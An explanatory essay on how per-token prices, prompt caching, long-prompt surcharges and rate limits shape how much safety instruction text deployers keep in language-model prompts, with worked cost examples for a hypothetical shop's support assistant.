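# How the cost of running AI models affects the safety instructions deployers keep

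## Safety instructions in a model's context, and who pays for them

Companies that build products on large language models steer those models mostly with written instructions, and they usually pay for the instructions by length each time the product calls the model. Some of these instructions tell the model what it must refuse, keep private, or check before it acts. Companies therefore have a financial reason to keep their safety rules short. They may not act on it, and cutting a rule may not harm anyone. No study has yet traced the full sequence from the price of text to a dropped safety rule to an injury.

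A hypothetical online shop runs a support assistant on a rented model. The shop is the deployer, the company that runs the product and decides what the model reads. The company that sells access to the model is the provider. The shop's staff have written a safety specification, a set of rules for the assistant: never reveal another customer's address, never refund more than $200 without a human's approval, and never tell anyone that a recalled heater is safe to use. With all their exceptions, the rules come to 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that models read and write and that providers charge for.

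The shop puts its specification in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer places before the user's messages. The model writes each reply from the text in its context window, which limits how much it can take into account at once. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows*, the system prompt, every message, the tool descriptions and the reply all count toward that limit. Anthropic's recent models have a window of a million tokens and its older ones 200,000, so the specification fills 0.2% of the larger window and 1% of the smaller, leaving enough room for a short support chat.

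Safety rules add to a deployer's costs mainly through repetition. The model keeps no memory of the previous call, so Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation every time. (A trial feature lets Anthropic's servers hold a conversation for a few minutes, so that the deployer sends only what is new.) Suppose a shop has three pages of safety rules, or 2,000 tokens, and a customer writes four messages, with the assistant looking up an order after each. Every lookup takes two calls, one in which the model asks for the record and one in which it reads the record and answers. The conversation therefore takes eight calls and includes 16,000 tokens of safety rules. At 10,000 conversations a day, the shop sends 160 million tokens of safety rules.

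Customers' messages are short by comparison. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts a typical user query at 50 to 200 tokens and the policy text before it at about 1,000 to 50,000. The second range is an estimate, since companies do not disclose it. The cost of the shop's 160 million tokens depends on the model, and providers discount repeated text.

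### Where the rules sit

Safety context means all the text in the context window that tells the model what it must not do or must check first. The system prompt is the obvious place for it, but product teams rarely publish theirs. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) collected 407 system prompts, most of them leaked or reconstructed, from 62 companies. Prompts for general chat assistants averaged 5,630 words, and those for narrow, embedded assistants averaged 1,368. The shop's assistant is nearest to the second group, and its specification alone would be longer than a typical whole prompt of that kind.

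Software that sorted the prompts' paragraphs by purpose assigned about 58% of the words to tools and protocols and about 5% to safety policy. If those figures are right, deleting all the safety policy would shorten the average prompt by about a twentieth, and a deployer who only wanted a smaller bill would start with the tool text. But 5% is probably too low an estimate of the share of safety instructions. The sorting was rough (73% correct on a sample of 48 paragraphs), and it gave each paragraph only one category, so a rule against deleting files without asking could easily have been counted as tool text. Patsakis and colleagues found the most emphatic language, the lines with NEVER or MUST NOT, far more often around tool use and file editing than around harmful content.

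A company with many policies may use software to pick the relevant ones for each message instead of sending them all to the model. *Signals and Queries* (Marcovitz, 2026) tested this for Parlant, a framework for customer-facing agents, with 36 airline policies. Asking a language model about each policy in turn took about 69,000 tokens and 36 calls per customer message. Marcovitz's filter saves tokens by comparing the conversation with example messages prepared in advance. In simulated conversations, the filter at its recommended setting missed 7 to 9% of the policies that a judge model considered relevant. Marcovitz stresses that missing a policy is much worse than including an unneeded one. An unneeded policy wastes a few hundred tokens, but an agent that isn't given the cancellation policy may cancel a ticket when it should have refused.

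Other rules govern what the model may do with its tools. For one set of experiments, *Mind the GAP* (2026) uses a 48-word suffix that tells the model to "verify that the requested action is authorized and appropriate for your role" before it calls any tool. Another suffix in the same experiments instead tells the model to call tools proactively. Ordinary product text can work against a safety rule in the same prompt, so including the rule doesn't guarantee that it will work.

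The last kind of safety context appears during the session. For example, a customer writes in her second message that the shop must not send anything to her old address because her former husband lives there. That rule exists only in the conversation history, so if it drops out, nobody at the shop can restore it. Deployers can also add rules during a session. Anthropic's recent models accept new system instructions partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the opening ones, so the shop could leave out its recall rule until a customer mentions a heater.

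Some protection comes from outside the context. Providers train models to refuse certain requests regardless of the prompt, and a deployer can have its own rules trained into the model instead of sending them in the prompt. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that this method shortened prompts by up to 97.3%. Another option is a guard classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that screens inputs or outputs against a safety policy. CoLaGuard, the system in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026), reads the user's prompt and the main model's response and labels each for safety. Training is largely a one-time expense for each model, while the shop would pay for a guard at every use.

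The length of a prompt is a poor guide to how many rules a product has, because rules can also be put elsewhere. *Arbiter* (2026) compares three coding agents, programs in which a model edits code and runs commands. The system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Code ran to 78,000 characters, against 27,000 for Google's Gemini CLI and 22,000 for OpenAI's Codex CLI. *Arbiter* attributes the differences to design, since a company can put the same control in the prompt, tool definitions, training or ordinary program code.

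### Who decides and who pays

The provider sets the price per token and the size of the context window, while the deployer chooses what text to include and pays for it. A missing safety rule may harm either of them, the user, or someone who never used the product.

If the shop's assistant forgets the refund limit, the shop loses the money. If it gives a woman's address to her former husband, she bears most of the harm, and the shop suffers only if a court, a regulator or the press later holds it responsible. The borne share, which is the fraction of the harm that falls on the deployer, is close to one for the refund rule and may be close to zero for the address rule. A shop that trimmed its specification purely to save money would keep the refund rule and might drop the address rule. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) makes the general point that AI developers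 who do not bear the full risk may spend less on safety and more on performance.

### The alignment tax

Safety researchers call costs of this sort the alignment tax, or safety tax. The term refers to the extra burden of making an AI system safe, compared with an equivalent system without the safety work. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a forum where much of this discussion takes place, includes developer time, extra computing and worse performance as well as money. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

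In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, divides the tax into lost performance, development costs, and delay before release. Leike would measure lost performance by the extra computing a safer model needs, while in use, to match the less safe one. If the safer model must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. Similarly, if the shop's calls would otherwise average 6,000 tokens of input, its specification adds a third to that input. Unlike the one-time cost of writing the rules, this cost recurs each time the shop sends them, which is 80,000 times a day.

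A prompt can leave a model's performance intact and still be expensive to run, as Askell, Bai and colleagues showed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They gave models of different sizes a 4,600-word prompt made up of fourteen exemplary conversations. Small models wrote worse code with the prompt, but the two largest wrote better code. Even so, the prompt used computation on every call and filled perhaps three-quarters of the 8,192-token context window, and Askell and colleagues went on to train its effect into the model instead. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) uses the term "alignment subsidy" for safety work that improves a system's performance. The refund limit may well be an alignment subsidy for the shop, but the address rule probably isn't.

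Leike thought that even a 10% alignment tax might be too much for companies selling model access, because their customers can switch so easily. That figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it applies only partly to deployers. Shoppers don't choose a shop by how much it spends on tokens, but a firm that sells automated support to a thousand shops at a thin margin is much closer to the case Leike had in mind.

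Cheaper computing may not protect safety either. Jensen and colleagues modelled a race between developers who each buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance grows with the computing spent on it raised to a power β, and safety grows with its own share raised to a power α. Safety also falls as performance rises, at a rate set by a third number, θ. When the developers are identical, a higher price for computing makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β, which means that spending more on both performance and safety would make the system less safe overall. The model is about developing dangerous technology and doesn't include prompts, so it offers only a reason for caution here. A deployer whose tokens become cheaper might keep more safety instructions, or might spend the savings on giving the assistant more tools that it could misuse.

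### How cost could remove a rule, and what else could

The most obvious way cost can affect safety instructions is through deliberate shortening of prompts. AWS's *AGENTCOST02-BP02 Cost optimize token consumption through efficient prompt engineering*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends compressing system prompts to the fewest tokens that still let the agent complete its tasks accurately. AWS tells teams to record the token count, task success rate and cost per task for every version of a prompt. Suppose the shop's address rule matters in one conversation in five thousand. An editor who deleted it would see the token count and cost fall while the success rate stayed the same. A filter like Marcovitz's is also a form of deliberate shortening, since the deployer picks the setting that determines its rate of misses. The guidance is good evidence that deployers hear this advice,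 but it doesn't show that any of them has cut a safety rule because of it.

Automatic summarising removes text without anyone choosing which rule to lose. When a session nears the limit of the context window, software can summarise or delete its earlier part, which is known as compaction. Anthropic recommends summarising as the main strategy for long conversations. The shop sends its system prompt with each request, so the specification should survive, but the customer's warning about her old address is in the history and survives only if the summary includes it. Cost is one reason for compaction, but a full window forces it even on a deployer willing to pay for more context.

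A cheaper model may follow the same safety instructions less reliably. Wang and colleagues gave several models the same written policies, which were decision trees about pictures, and checked whether the answers complied. On the most complex text-only policies, Claude 4 Sonnet was right 90% of the time, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that anyone can download, was right 13% of the time. The policies were puzzles rather than safety rules, and newer models have replaced both models, so a deployer choosing today should not expect a gap of the same size. A cheaper model may also have a smaller context window, which brings back the first two problems.

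A short prompt doesn't prove that a deployer cut safety instructions to save money, because there are good reasons to shorten prompts that are unrelated to money. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall fall as the context grows. Marcovitz adds that the chance of obeying every instruction is roughly the success rate for one instruction raised to the power of the number of instructions. A model that follows each rule 99% of the time would obey all the rules in a list of 36 about 70% of the time, and all the rules in a list of 18 about 83% of the time. A deployer that halves its list may therefore get better compliance with the rules it keeps, but it then relies on the model's training and any checks it has elsewhere to cover the rules it removed.

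Newer models may also need fewer rules. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. It attributes the change to instructions that contradicted one another and to the models' improved judgement, and does not mention cost. However, some of the old guidance was meant to prevent worst cases such as deleted files, and coding scores don't measure how often a model wrongly deletes files.

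All these explanations predict a shorter prompt, but their other predictions differ. A deployer who cuts to save money should cut most where traffic is heaviest, and cut less as tokens get cheaper. One who cuts to improve quality would do so even if tokens were free, and should have test results for the behaviour the deleted rules controlled. A cut that relies on a newer model's judgement is justified only for that model. Anthropic limited its own cut in this way, and a deployer who copies the short prompt to an older or cheaper model can't use the same justification.

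## What safety instructions cost at per-token prices

How much a deployer could save by cutting safety text depends on four numbers:

monthly cost = safety tokens × input price per token × calls per task × tasks per month

The input price is what the provider charges for text the model reads. Providers charge a separate, higher price for text the model writes. The formula applies the full input price to every call, so its results are too high for deployers who make good use of prompt caching, which discounts repeated text.

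In December 2026, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a million input tokens cost $0.10 on Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's model for simple, high-volume work. They cost $2 on Sonnet 5.5, $4 on Opus 5.5 and $8 on Fable 5.2, the company's model for demanding reasoning and long tasks. Including a 2,000-token safety specification in a million calls adds two billion input tokens, which cost $200 on Haiku, $4,000 on Sonnet, $8,000 on Opus and $16,000 on Fable.

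The hypothetical shop makes 80,000 calls a day, or 2.4 million in a 30-day month, so its specification would cost $480 a month on Haiku and $19,200 on Opus. An editor would probably consider one rule at a time. If the rule about customers' addresses takes 100 tokens, it costs the shop $24 a month on Haiku and $960 on Opus. Saving $24 a month is probably not enough to justify a meeting, but reviewing twenty rules that each cost $960 on Opus might well justify a week of someone's time.

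These are list prices. Anthropic negotiates discounts with some large customers, and it charges 10% more for recent models if the deployer wants all processing done in the United States.

### The share of each call

Take one call to Opus 5.5 with 2,000 tokens of safety text, 1,000 tokens of other input and a 500-token reply. The safety text costs $0.008, the other input $0.004, and the reply, at $20 per million tokens, $0.010. Safety text therefore makes up about 36% of a 2.2-cent call. The share would be the same on Haiku, Sonnet or Fable, because on all four models Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input:

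safety share = safety tokens ÷ (all input tokens + 5 × output tokens)

Safety text's share of the cost drops quickly as the rest of the call grows, to 19% with 6,000 tokens of other input. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers generally bill this as output, as Google does for its Gemini models. If the model in the first example reasoned for 3,000 tokens before its reply, safety text would make up about 10% of the cost.

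Safety text makes up the largest share of a call's cost in short exchanges with short answers, but even a large share can be a trivial sum. A deployer who follows Anthropic's recommendation to use Haiku for simple tasks pays a fiftieth of a cent per call for the whole specification.

Agents call the model many times to finish one task, and each call includes the safety specification. At 50 calls per task, a 2,000-token specification adds 100,000 tokens, which cost $0.01 on Haiku, $0.40 on Opus and $0.80 on Fable. A company running 10,000 such tasks a month on Opus would pay $4,000 a month for the specification.

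But the rest of the bill grows faster, because the agent also resends its growing history on every call. Suppose the first prompt has 3,000 tokens, including the specification, and every call adds 1,500 tokens of tool results and model output to the history. By the fiftieth call, the prompt has reached 76,500 tokens. The whole task costs about $8.45 on Opus without caching. Safety text is less than 5% of that, so a deployer who wanted to save money would start with the history.

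Tools can also cost more than rules. Anthropic's browser tools add about 6,600 tokens to each request, which is more than three times as long as the shop's specification. One web search costs one cent, slightly more than sending the specification to Opus once.

### Prices at other providers

OpenAI's prices are close to Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens, the same as Fable, and GPT-6.2 Sol at $2, the same as Sonnet. An earlier OpenAI price table lists the small GPT-6 Luna at $0.10, the same as Haiku.

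Google has more intermediate prices. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists $3 for Gemini 4 Neon, $1.50 for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and $4 for Gemini 4 Argon since a promotion ended on November 30.

The Chinese company DeepSeek also charges by the token for both input and output, according to its *Models & Pricing*, and its V4 models accept up to a million tokens of context. DeepSeek's earlier published rates were $0.14 for V4-Flash and $0.435 for V4-Pro. They show how low the price of a capable model has been, but a deployer shouldn't base a budget on them.

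| Model | Input price per million tokens | 2,000 safety tokens over a million calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $200 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (earlier rate) | $0.14 | $280 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $600 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (earlier rate) | $0.435 | $870 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until December 31, 2026 | $0.75 | $1,500 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $3,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $4,000 |
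| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $6,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon | $4 | $8,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $16,000 |

The most expensive models in the table cost 80 times as much as the cheapest. Editing safety instructions could not save that much, so a deployer worried about cost has a stronger reason to switch models than to shorten them.

Comparisons between companies are approximate because each model's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, may divide the same specification differently. Tokenizers can also differ within one company. Anthropic's newer one produces about 30% more tokens than its older one for the same text, so although Sonnet 5.5 costs a third less per token than Sonnet 4.5, sending it the same safety rules costs only about 13% less.

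### When a few more tokens raise the price of the whole prompt

On some models, the price per token rises once a prompt passes a certain length, and the higher price applies to the whole request. The input price for Haiku 5.5 rises from $0.10 to $0.50 per million tokens once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens. Cached text counts toward that threshold.

A 99,000-token prompt on Haiku costs $0.0099. Adding 2,000 tokens of safety text raises the cost of the whole prompt to $0.0505, because every input token is now billed at five times the price. The safety text therefore adds about $0.04, or roughly $20 per million safety tokens, which is 200 times the list price. Over a million such calls, it adds about $40,600 instead of $200. The price of output also rises fivefold.

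In general, if a prompt of L tokens costs p per token, and adding S tokens pushes it past a step where the price becomes m times as high, the addition costs:

extra cost = (m − 1) × p × L + m × p × S

For Haiku, the first term is $0.0396 and the second is $0.001, so almost all of the increase comes from charging more for text that was already there.

Opus 5.5 has no price step, and Anthropic charges the same rate per token for a 900,000-token request as for a 9,000-token one, so 2,000 safety tokens always add $0.008. Adding the specification to a prompt just below Haiku's limit therefore costs five times as much on Haiku as on Opus. The complete 101,000-token prompt is still cheaper on Haiku, at about 5 cents compared with 40 cents on Opus.

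The specification triggers the higher price only when the rest of the prompt has between 98,000 and 100,000 tokens. A deployer with short chats will never reach that range, but an agent whose history keeps growing passes through it once per session. If the agent in the earlier example ran on Haiku and kept going, its specification would trigger the higher price two calls earlier and add about eight cents. By then the session would have cost about 35 cents, including 1.3 cents for sending the specification 65 times.

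The extra four cents is a real problem only for a deployer that fills every prompt to just under the limit, perhaps with as many retrieved documents as will fit, because it would pay the extra amount on every call. But it could get back under the limit by removing any 1,000 tokens, and an old document may be easier to give up than a safety rule.

Larger models can have much bigger price jumps. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, when a prompt exceeds 272,000 input tokens, the full request is charged at twice the normal input rate and one and a half times the normal output rate. At $10 per million input tokens, adding 2,000 safety tokens to a 271,000-token prompt would raise the input cost by $2.75, from $2.71 to $5.46. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), a software directory entry, describes the same rule for the newer model, although OpenAI's current price table has no separate column for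 long prompts. If the directory is right, the same addition would cost $2.20 on the newer model.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $2 per million tokens, which doubles to $4 for prompts longer than 200,000 tokens. Gemini 4 Argon's per-token price is the same at any prompt length, according to Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026), a guide for developers.

Providers also change these rules. Anthropic used to charge roughly double for input on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 once a prompt passed about 200,000 tokens. When it dropped the surcharge, the developer news site daily.dev predicted that developers would have less need for systems that retrieve only selected text, which they had built partly to save money. The site gave no count of developers who had changed their systems. If the prediction is correct, long-prompt surcharges affect what developers include in prompts, and removing them could make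 deployers less inclined to filter their policies. Anthropic has since introduced a long-prompt surcharge on Haiku 5.5, starting at about 100,000 tokens.

### Falling prices and growing use

If cost drives deployers to cut safety rules, the pressure should ease as tokens get cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of what models can do, was falling about 13-fold a year.

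Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, put the fall at five- to tenfold a year. They collected archived token prices from April 2024 to October 2025, using the cheapest offer for each model, and multiplied them by the number of tokens the model used on a benchmark. Then they fitted this equation:

log(benchmark price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit of a score Y is ln(Y / (1 − Y)), which spreads out scores close to 0% or 100%. The coefficient β₂ is the change in log price over time for a fixed score. With time in years and natural logarithms, a tenfold annual fall in price corresponds to a β₂ of about −2.3.

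For their main estimate, Gundlach and colleagues left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. With all models included, prices fell a little over half as fast. The evidence is strongest for GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, with 138 price points from 93 models. The coding test SWE-bench Verified had only 21 price points, too few to rule out the possibility that there was no progress.

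Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate better technology from other causes of falling prices. They looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can host and which should therefore sell close to cost, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. That left a gain of about threefold a year, which they attribute to more efficient algorithms. The rest of the price decline came from cheaper hardware and probably from competition, which could weaken.

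A deployer's safety bill may not fall at these rates. A five- to tenfold annual drop in prices would cut an $8,000 bill to between $800 and $1,600 after a year, but only if the deployer switched to the cheapest model then offering the same performance. Prices also fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest science scores but only 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. A simple support assistant is probably closer to the low end, where the $8,000 would become about $4,700. And the benchmark price covers everything the model reads and writes to finish the test, while the cost of safety text depends only on the input price.

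Prices for successive models in the same range have fallen more slowly. Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 each cost 80% as much as their predecessors, and that GPT-6.2 Sol costs half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is consistent with the much steeper benchmark trend because the newer models are also more capable. A deployer who always buys the top model gets most of the progress as better performance and only a little as a lower bill.

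Some prices rise when introductory pricing ends. The price of Gemini 4 Argon doubled from $2 to $4 on December 1, and the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash will double from $0.75 to $1.50 on January 1, 2027. If the shop used Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same specification would go from $3,600 to $7,200 a month. Researchers could use these increases as a fairly direct test of whether cost leads deployers to cut safety text. If it does, prompts on these models should get shorter soon after the increase, compared with prompts on models whose price stayed the same.

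Meanwhile, tasks have been using more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell sharply, but the total cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose because people wanted better models, which were larger and reasoned at greater length. On SWE-bench Verified, the average cost rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, and some models cost thousands of dollars to test.

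The trend isn't universal. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra did better in several evaluations with substantially fewer output tokens, and that its estimated cost per task was lower than for earlier models despite the higher price per token. OpenAI is describing its own product, but there's no obvious reason a more capable model should always need more text to finish a job.

Longer reasoning within a call raises the total bill but not the cost of the safety instructions, while additional calls raise both. If the shop replaced its eight-call assistant with a 50-call agent and the input price fell to a fifth of its current level, its safety instructions would cost 25% more per conversation.

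Most of the evidence on total spending concerns providers. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, and this spending has been growing about fourfold a year. Part of the money goes to developing new models, so the figure doesn't measure what deployers pay for prompts. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's hardware capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, which suggests that cheaper tokens have not reduced the use of computing.

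This could keep deployers under pressure even as the price per token falls. A finance department sees the monthly total and may ask for shorter prompts if it rises. Finding out whether finance departments do this would require surveying deployers, since providers' accounts can't show it.

### Speed and rate limits

Safety instructions can also delay replies, because a model has to process its input before it starts replying. The delay matters most in live conversation. For a 2,000-token specification, it is probably small compared with the time the model spends reasoning and writing, though it depends on the model and the hardware.

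Some deployers will pay surcharges for speed. Anthropic's fast mode doubles the price of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 for output up to two and a half times as fast. OpenAI also charges double for a fast mode, and its "Ultrafast" service for GPT-6.2 Astra costs three times the standard rate, rising to six times in March 2027. Google charges 1.8 times the standard rate for priority service on Gemini 4 Neon.

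These surcharges apply to input as well. In Anthropic's fast mode, a million calls with the shop's specification cost $16,000 on Opus instead of $8,000, even though the advertised speedup is in output. Trimming the rules therefore saves a deployer twice as much in fast mode. Work that can wait is cheaper. Anthropic halves its prices for batch jobs, and OpenAI takes 30% off eligible requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% off those that can wait up to eight. A company checking old support chats overnight can afford a longer specification than one answering customers live.

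OpenAI charges for its GPT-Live voice models by the minute rather than by the token, at $0.05 per active minute for the newest version. Under this kind of pricing, adding a safety rule does not directly raise the bill.

Rate limits restrict how much a deployer can send. The lowest paid tier that OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra allows 5,000 requests and a million tokens per minute. Counting only input, a deployer sending 1,000 tokens per call would reach the token limit at 1,000 calls per minute, or at 333 if each call also included a 2,000-token specification. At the highest listed tier, which allows 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens per minute, the same specification would lower the maximum only from 15,000 calls per minute to about 13,300.

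The shop averages 56 calls a minute. If each call has 6,000 input tokens besides the specification, and traffic in a busy hour is two and a half times the average, the shop would need about 830,000 input tokens a minute without the specification and 1.1 million with it. At the lowest tier, the specification would push the shop over the limit, and some customers would have to wait or get an error. OpenAI automatically raises a deployer's limits as the deployer's usage and spending grow, so the problem should mostly affect new or small companies.

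For the smallest deployers, safety text may count only against a usage limit. Google offers Gemini 3.8 Flash free at low volumes, on the condition that it may use the content to improve its products. A hobbyist on that plan pays nothing for safety text but has a smaller allowance, which a long specification could use up sooner.

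## How prompt caching changes that cost

The calculations so far mostly use the full input price for every request that repeats the same rules. The large providers offer prompt caching, which stores the computation for the opening part of a prompt so that later requests with the same opening cost less. The discount on Anthropic's more expensive models is now 95% or more. For a busy deployer whose rules rarely change, this removes most of the financial reason to shorten them.

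### What the provider stores

A language model calculates a set of numbers, called keys and values, for each token of its input and uses them again when it processes later tokens. These numbers depend only on the token and the tokens before it. If two customers' requests begin with the same 2,000 tokens, the numbers for those tokens are the same even if the rest of the requests differ, so the provider can calculate them once and reuse them.

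The provider stores these numbers rather than the text, as OpenAI explains in its caching guide. They can be compact. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* puts them at 890 bytes per token for DeepSeek's newest model. At that size, the numbers for the hypothetical shop's specification would take up about 1.8 megabytes.

In the process that Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes, the deployer marks where the reusable part of the prompt ends, or lets Anthropic's software choose. On the first request, the model processes the whole prompt, and the system stores the results for the text before the mark under a hash, a short code computed from that text. On the next request, the system computes the hash again and looks for a match. If it finds one less than five minutes old, the model starts from the stored results and processes only the text that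 follows. Each use restarts the five minutes at no extra charge.

The match must be exact, so a single changed character breaks it. Anthropic puts the tool descriptions first in every prompt, then the system prompt, then the messages. Editing a tool description therefore invalidates the whole cache. Editing the system prompt invalidates the cached system prompt and messages, while adding a message at the end leaves the cache intact.

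Caching doesn't change how the model uses the rules. Cached text takes up as much of the context window as any other text, so the quality reasons for keeping a prompt short still apply.

### Break-even and the cached price

Anthropic's charge for storing text, called a cache write, is 1.25 times the normal input price for five minutes and twice the normal price for an hour. Its charge for reusing that text, called a cache read, is 0.1 times the normal price on most models, 0.05 times on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 0.025 times on Fable 5.2.

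Let w be the write multiplier and r the read multiplier. Without caching, sending a text n times costs n times its normal price. With caching, the first use costs w and the other n − 1 uses cost r each, so caching is cheaper when

w + (n − 1) × r < n

which rearranges to

n > (w − r) ÷ (1 − r)

With r = 0.1, the right-hand side is 1.28 for the five-minute cache, so caching saves money from the second use. For the one-hour cache it is 2.11, so caching saves money from the third use. The lower read prices on newer models don't change the number of uses needed for either cache.

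The earlier call to Opus 5.5 had 2,000 tokens of safety text, 1,000 tokens of other input and a 500-token reply. Reading the safety text from the cache cuts its cost from $0.008 to $0.0004, and its share of the call's total cost from about 36% to about 3%.

With caching, the shop's specification would cost about $960 a month on Opus instead of $19,200, and $48 on Haiku instead of $480. The 100-token rule about customers' addresses would cost $48 a month on Opus instead of $960, so a week spent reviewing such rules would be much harder to justify. The shop averages almost one call a second, so its cache would seldom expire, and storing the specification again after it did would cost one cent.

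Caching also narrows the price gap between models. Uncached input costs 80 times as much on Fable as on Haiku, but cached input costs only 20 times as much. A cached token costs the same on Fable as on Opus, so a deployer who switches between them saves nothing on its fixed rules.

The 50-call agent from the previous section benefits even more, because it can cache its growing history as well as its rules. Its task on Opus cost $8.45 without caching. If the agent stores each new piece of history once and reads it from the cache on every later call, the task costs about $1.27. The specification's share of the cost falls from 40 cents to 3 cents.

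### When a longer prompt costs less

Providers don't cache very short prompt openings. Anthropic's minimum is 512 tokens on its current models and as high as 4,096 on some older ones. If an opening is too short, Anthropic charges the full price for it and returns no error message.

A deployer with a short prompt can therefore sometimes save money by adding text. Suppose the fixed opening has s tokens, the minimum is m, and the deployer reuses the text so often that the cost of storing it hardly matters. Padding the opening to m tokens is cheaper when

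s > r × m

On Opus, cached tokens cost 5% of the normal input price (r = 0.05), and a prompt must have at least 512 tokens to be cached (m = 512). Caching therefore saves money on any opening of 26 tokens or more, even if the deployer has to lengthen it to reach the minimum. Sending a 300-token prompt a million times costs $1,200 without caching. If the deployer adds 212 tokens of safety rules and caches the prompt, the cost falls to about $102.

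OpenAI gives a fuller formula that includes the cost of writing to the cache. For N uses, padding is cheaper when s > m × (r + (w − r) ÷ N). On Opus with the five-minute cache, the threshold is 88 tokens for ten uses and 27 for a thousand.

Under the same rule, shortening a prompt can make it more expensive. Cutting a 600-token opening to 500 tokens on Opus raises its cost over a million calls from $120 to $2,000, because the shorter version no longer qualifies for caching. A team could make this mistake if it followed AWS's advice to use the fewest possible tokens and didn't check the minimum length for caching.

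The effect probably matters mostly for small jobs, such as sorting messages into categories. The average embedded assistant in Patsakis and colleagues' collection had a prompt well above Anthropic's current minimum, though Google's minimum is higher, at 4,096 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the shop's 2,000-token specification were its only fixed text and each customer sent a single message, a million calls would cost $1,500 at the current promotional price. Padding the opening to 4,096 tokens would cut that to about $307, so the shop could double the length of its rules and pay about a fifth as much. It could also use other text as padding. OpenAI suggests instructions, examples or reference material, and advises deployers to check that the model's behaviour stays stable.

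### Where caching does not help

If calls come more than five minutes apart, the short cache expires between them. The deployer then pays to store the text every time and never reuses it, which costs 25% more than not caching. The one-hour cache lasts through some of these gaps. But a deployer with so little traffic usually has a small bill. A hundred calls a day with the shop's specification cost 80 cents a day on Opus at the full price.

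Caching is harder for a firm that runs assistants for a thousand shops. If each shop has its own prompt and makes a hundred calls a day, its calls come about 14 minutes apart, and sending 2,000 tokens of rules with every call costs the firm $800 a day across all the shops. The firm can reduce this by putting the rules that all shops share before each shop's own rules. If 1,500 of the 2,000 tokens are shared and the tool lists are identical, the daily cost falls to about $230.

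Separate companies can't share a cache. Anthropic keeps each organisation's cache separate even if two organisations send identical prompts, and on most platforms it also separates the workspaces within an organisation. OpenAI doesn't share caches between organisations, and Google Cloud separates them by project. If a trade body published a standard safety specification, every company that adopted it would pay to store its own copy. The separation helps protect privacy. OpenAI warns that someone could submit guessed prompts and learn from cache hits whether another user had already sent the same text.

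Text that differs between customers raises costs when it comes at the top of a prompt. If the shop began its system prompt with the customer's name, it would have to store the specification again for each of its 300,000 monthly conversations, and the monthly cost on Opus would rise from $960 to $3,840. Putting the name after the specification avoids this increase.

Changing models also loses the cache, because one model can't use the numbers another has calculated and stored. Suppose the 50-call agent has built up 75,000 tokens of history on Opus. Reading them from the cache costs 1.5 cents. Sending one easy step to Sonnet instead would mean storing the whole history there for about 19 cents, even though Sonnet is the cheaper model. Haiku is so cheap that storing the history there would cost only 0.9 cents. Switching between standard and fast mode, or turning web search on or off, also invalidates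 the cached system prompt and conversation, which can be costly.

### Fixed rules and rules that change

These prices favour a fixed block of rules over rules that software picks for each message, as Marcovitz's filter does. If the selected text changes with every message and the deployer pays full price for it, the filter costs less than caching the full set only when it selects a fraction smaller than r. On Opus, the filter would have to leave out more than 95% of the text. Picking 400 of the shop's 2,000 tokens would cost $1,600 over a million calls, while sending all 2,000 from the cache would cost $400. A deployer might still accept the higher cost of the filter because models follow short lists better.

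Editing the rules during a long session costs even more. If the 50-call agent's deployer inserts one sentence into the system prompt just before the last call, the agent has to cache about 75,000 tokens again. This adds about 36 cents, roughly twelve times the cost of including the whole specification in all fifty calls. Deleting a sentence would also break the cache, so caching also discourages a deployer from dropping safety rules partway through a session.

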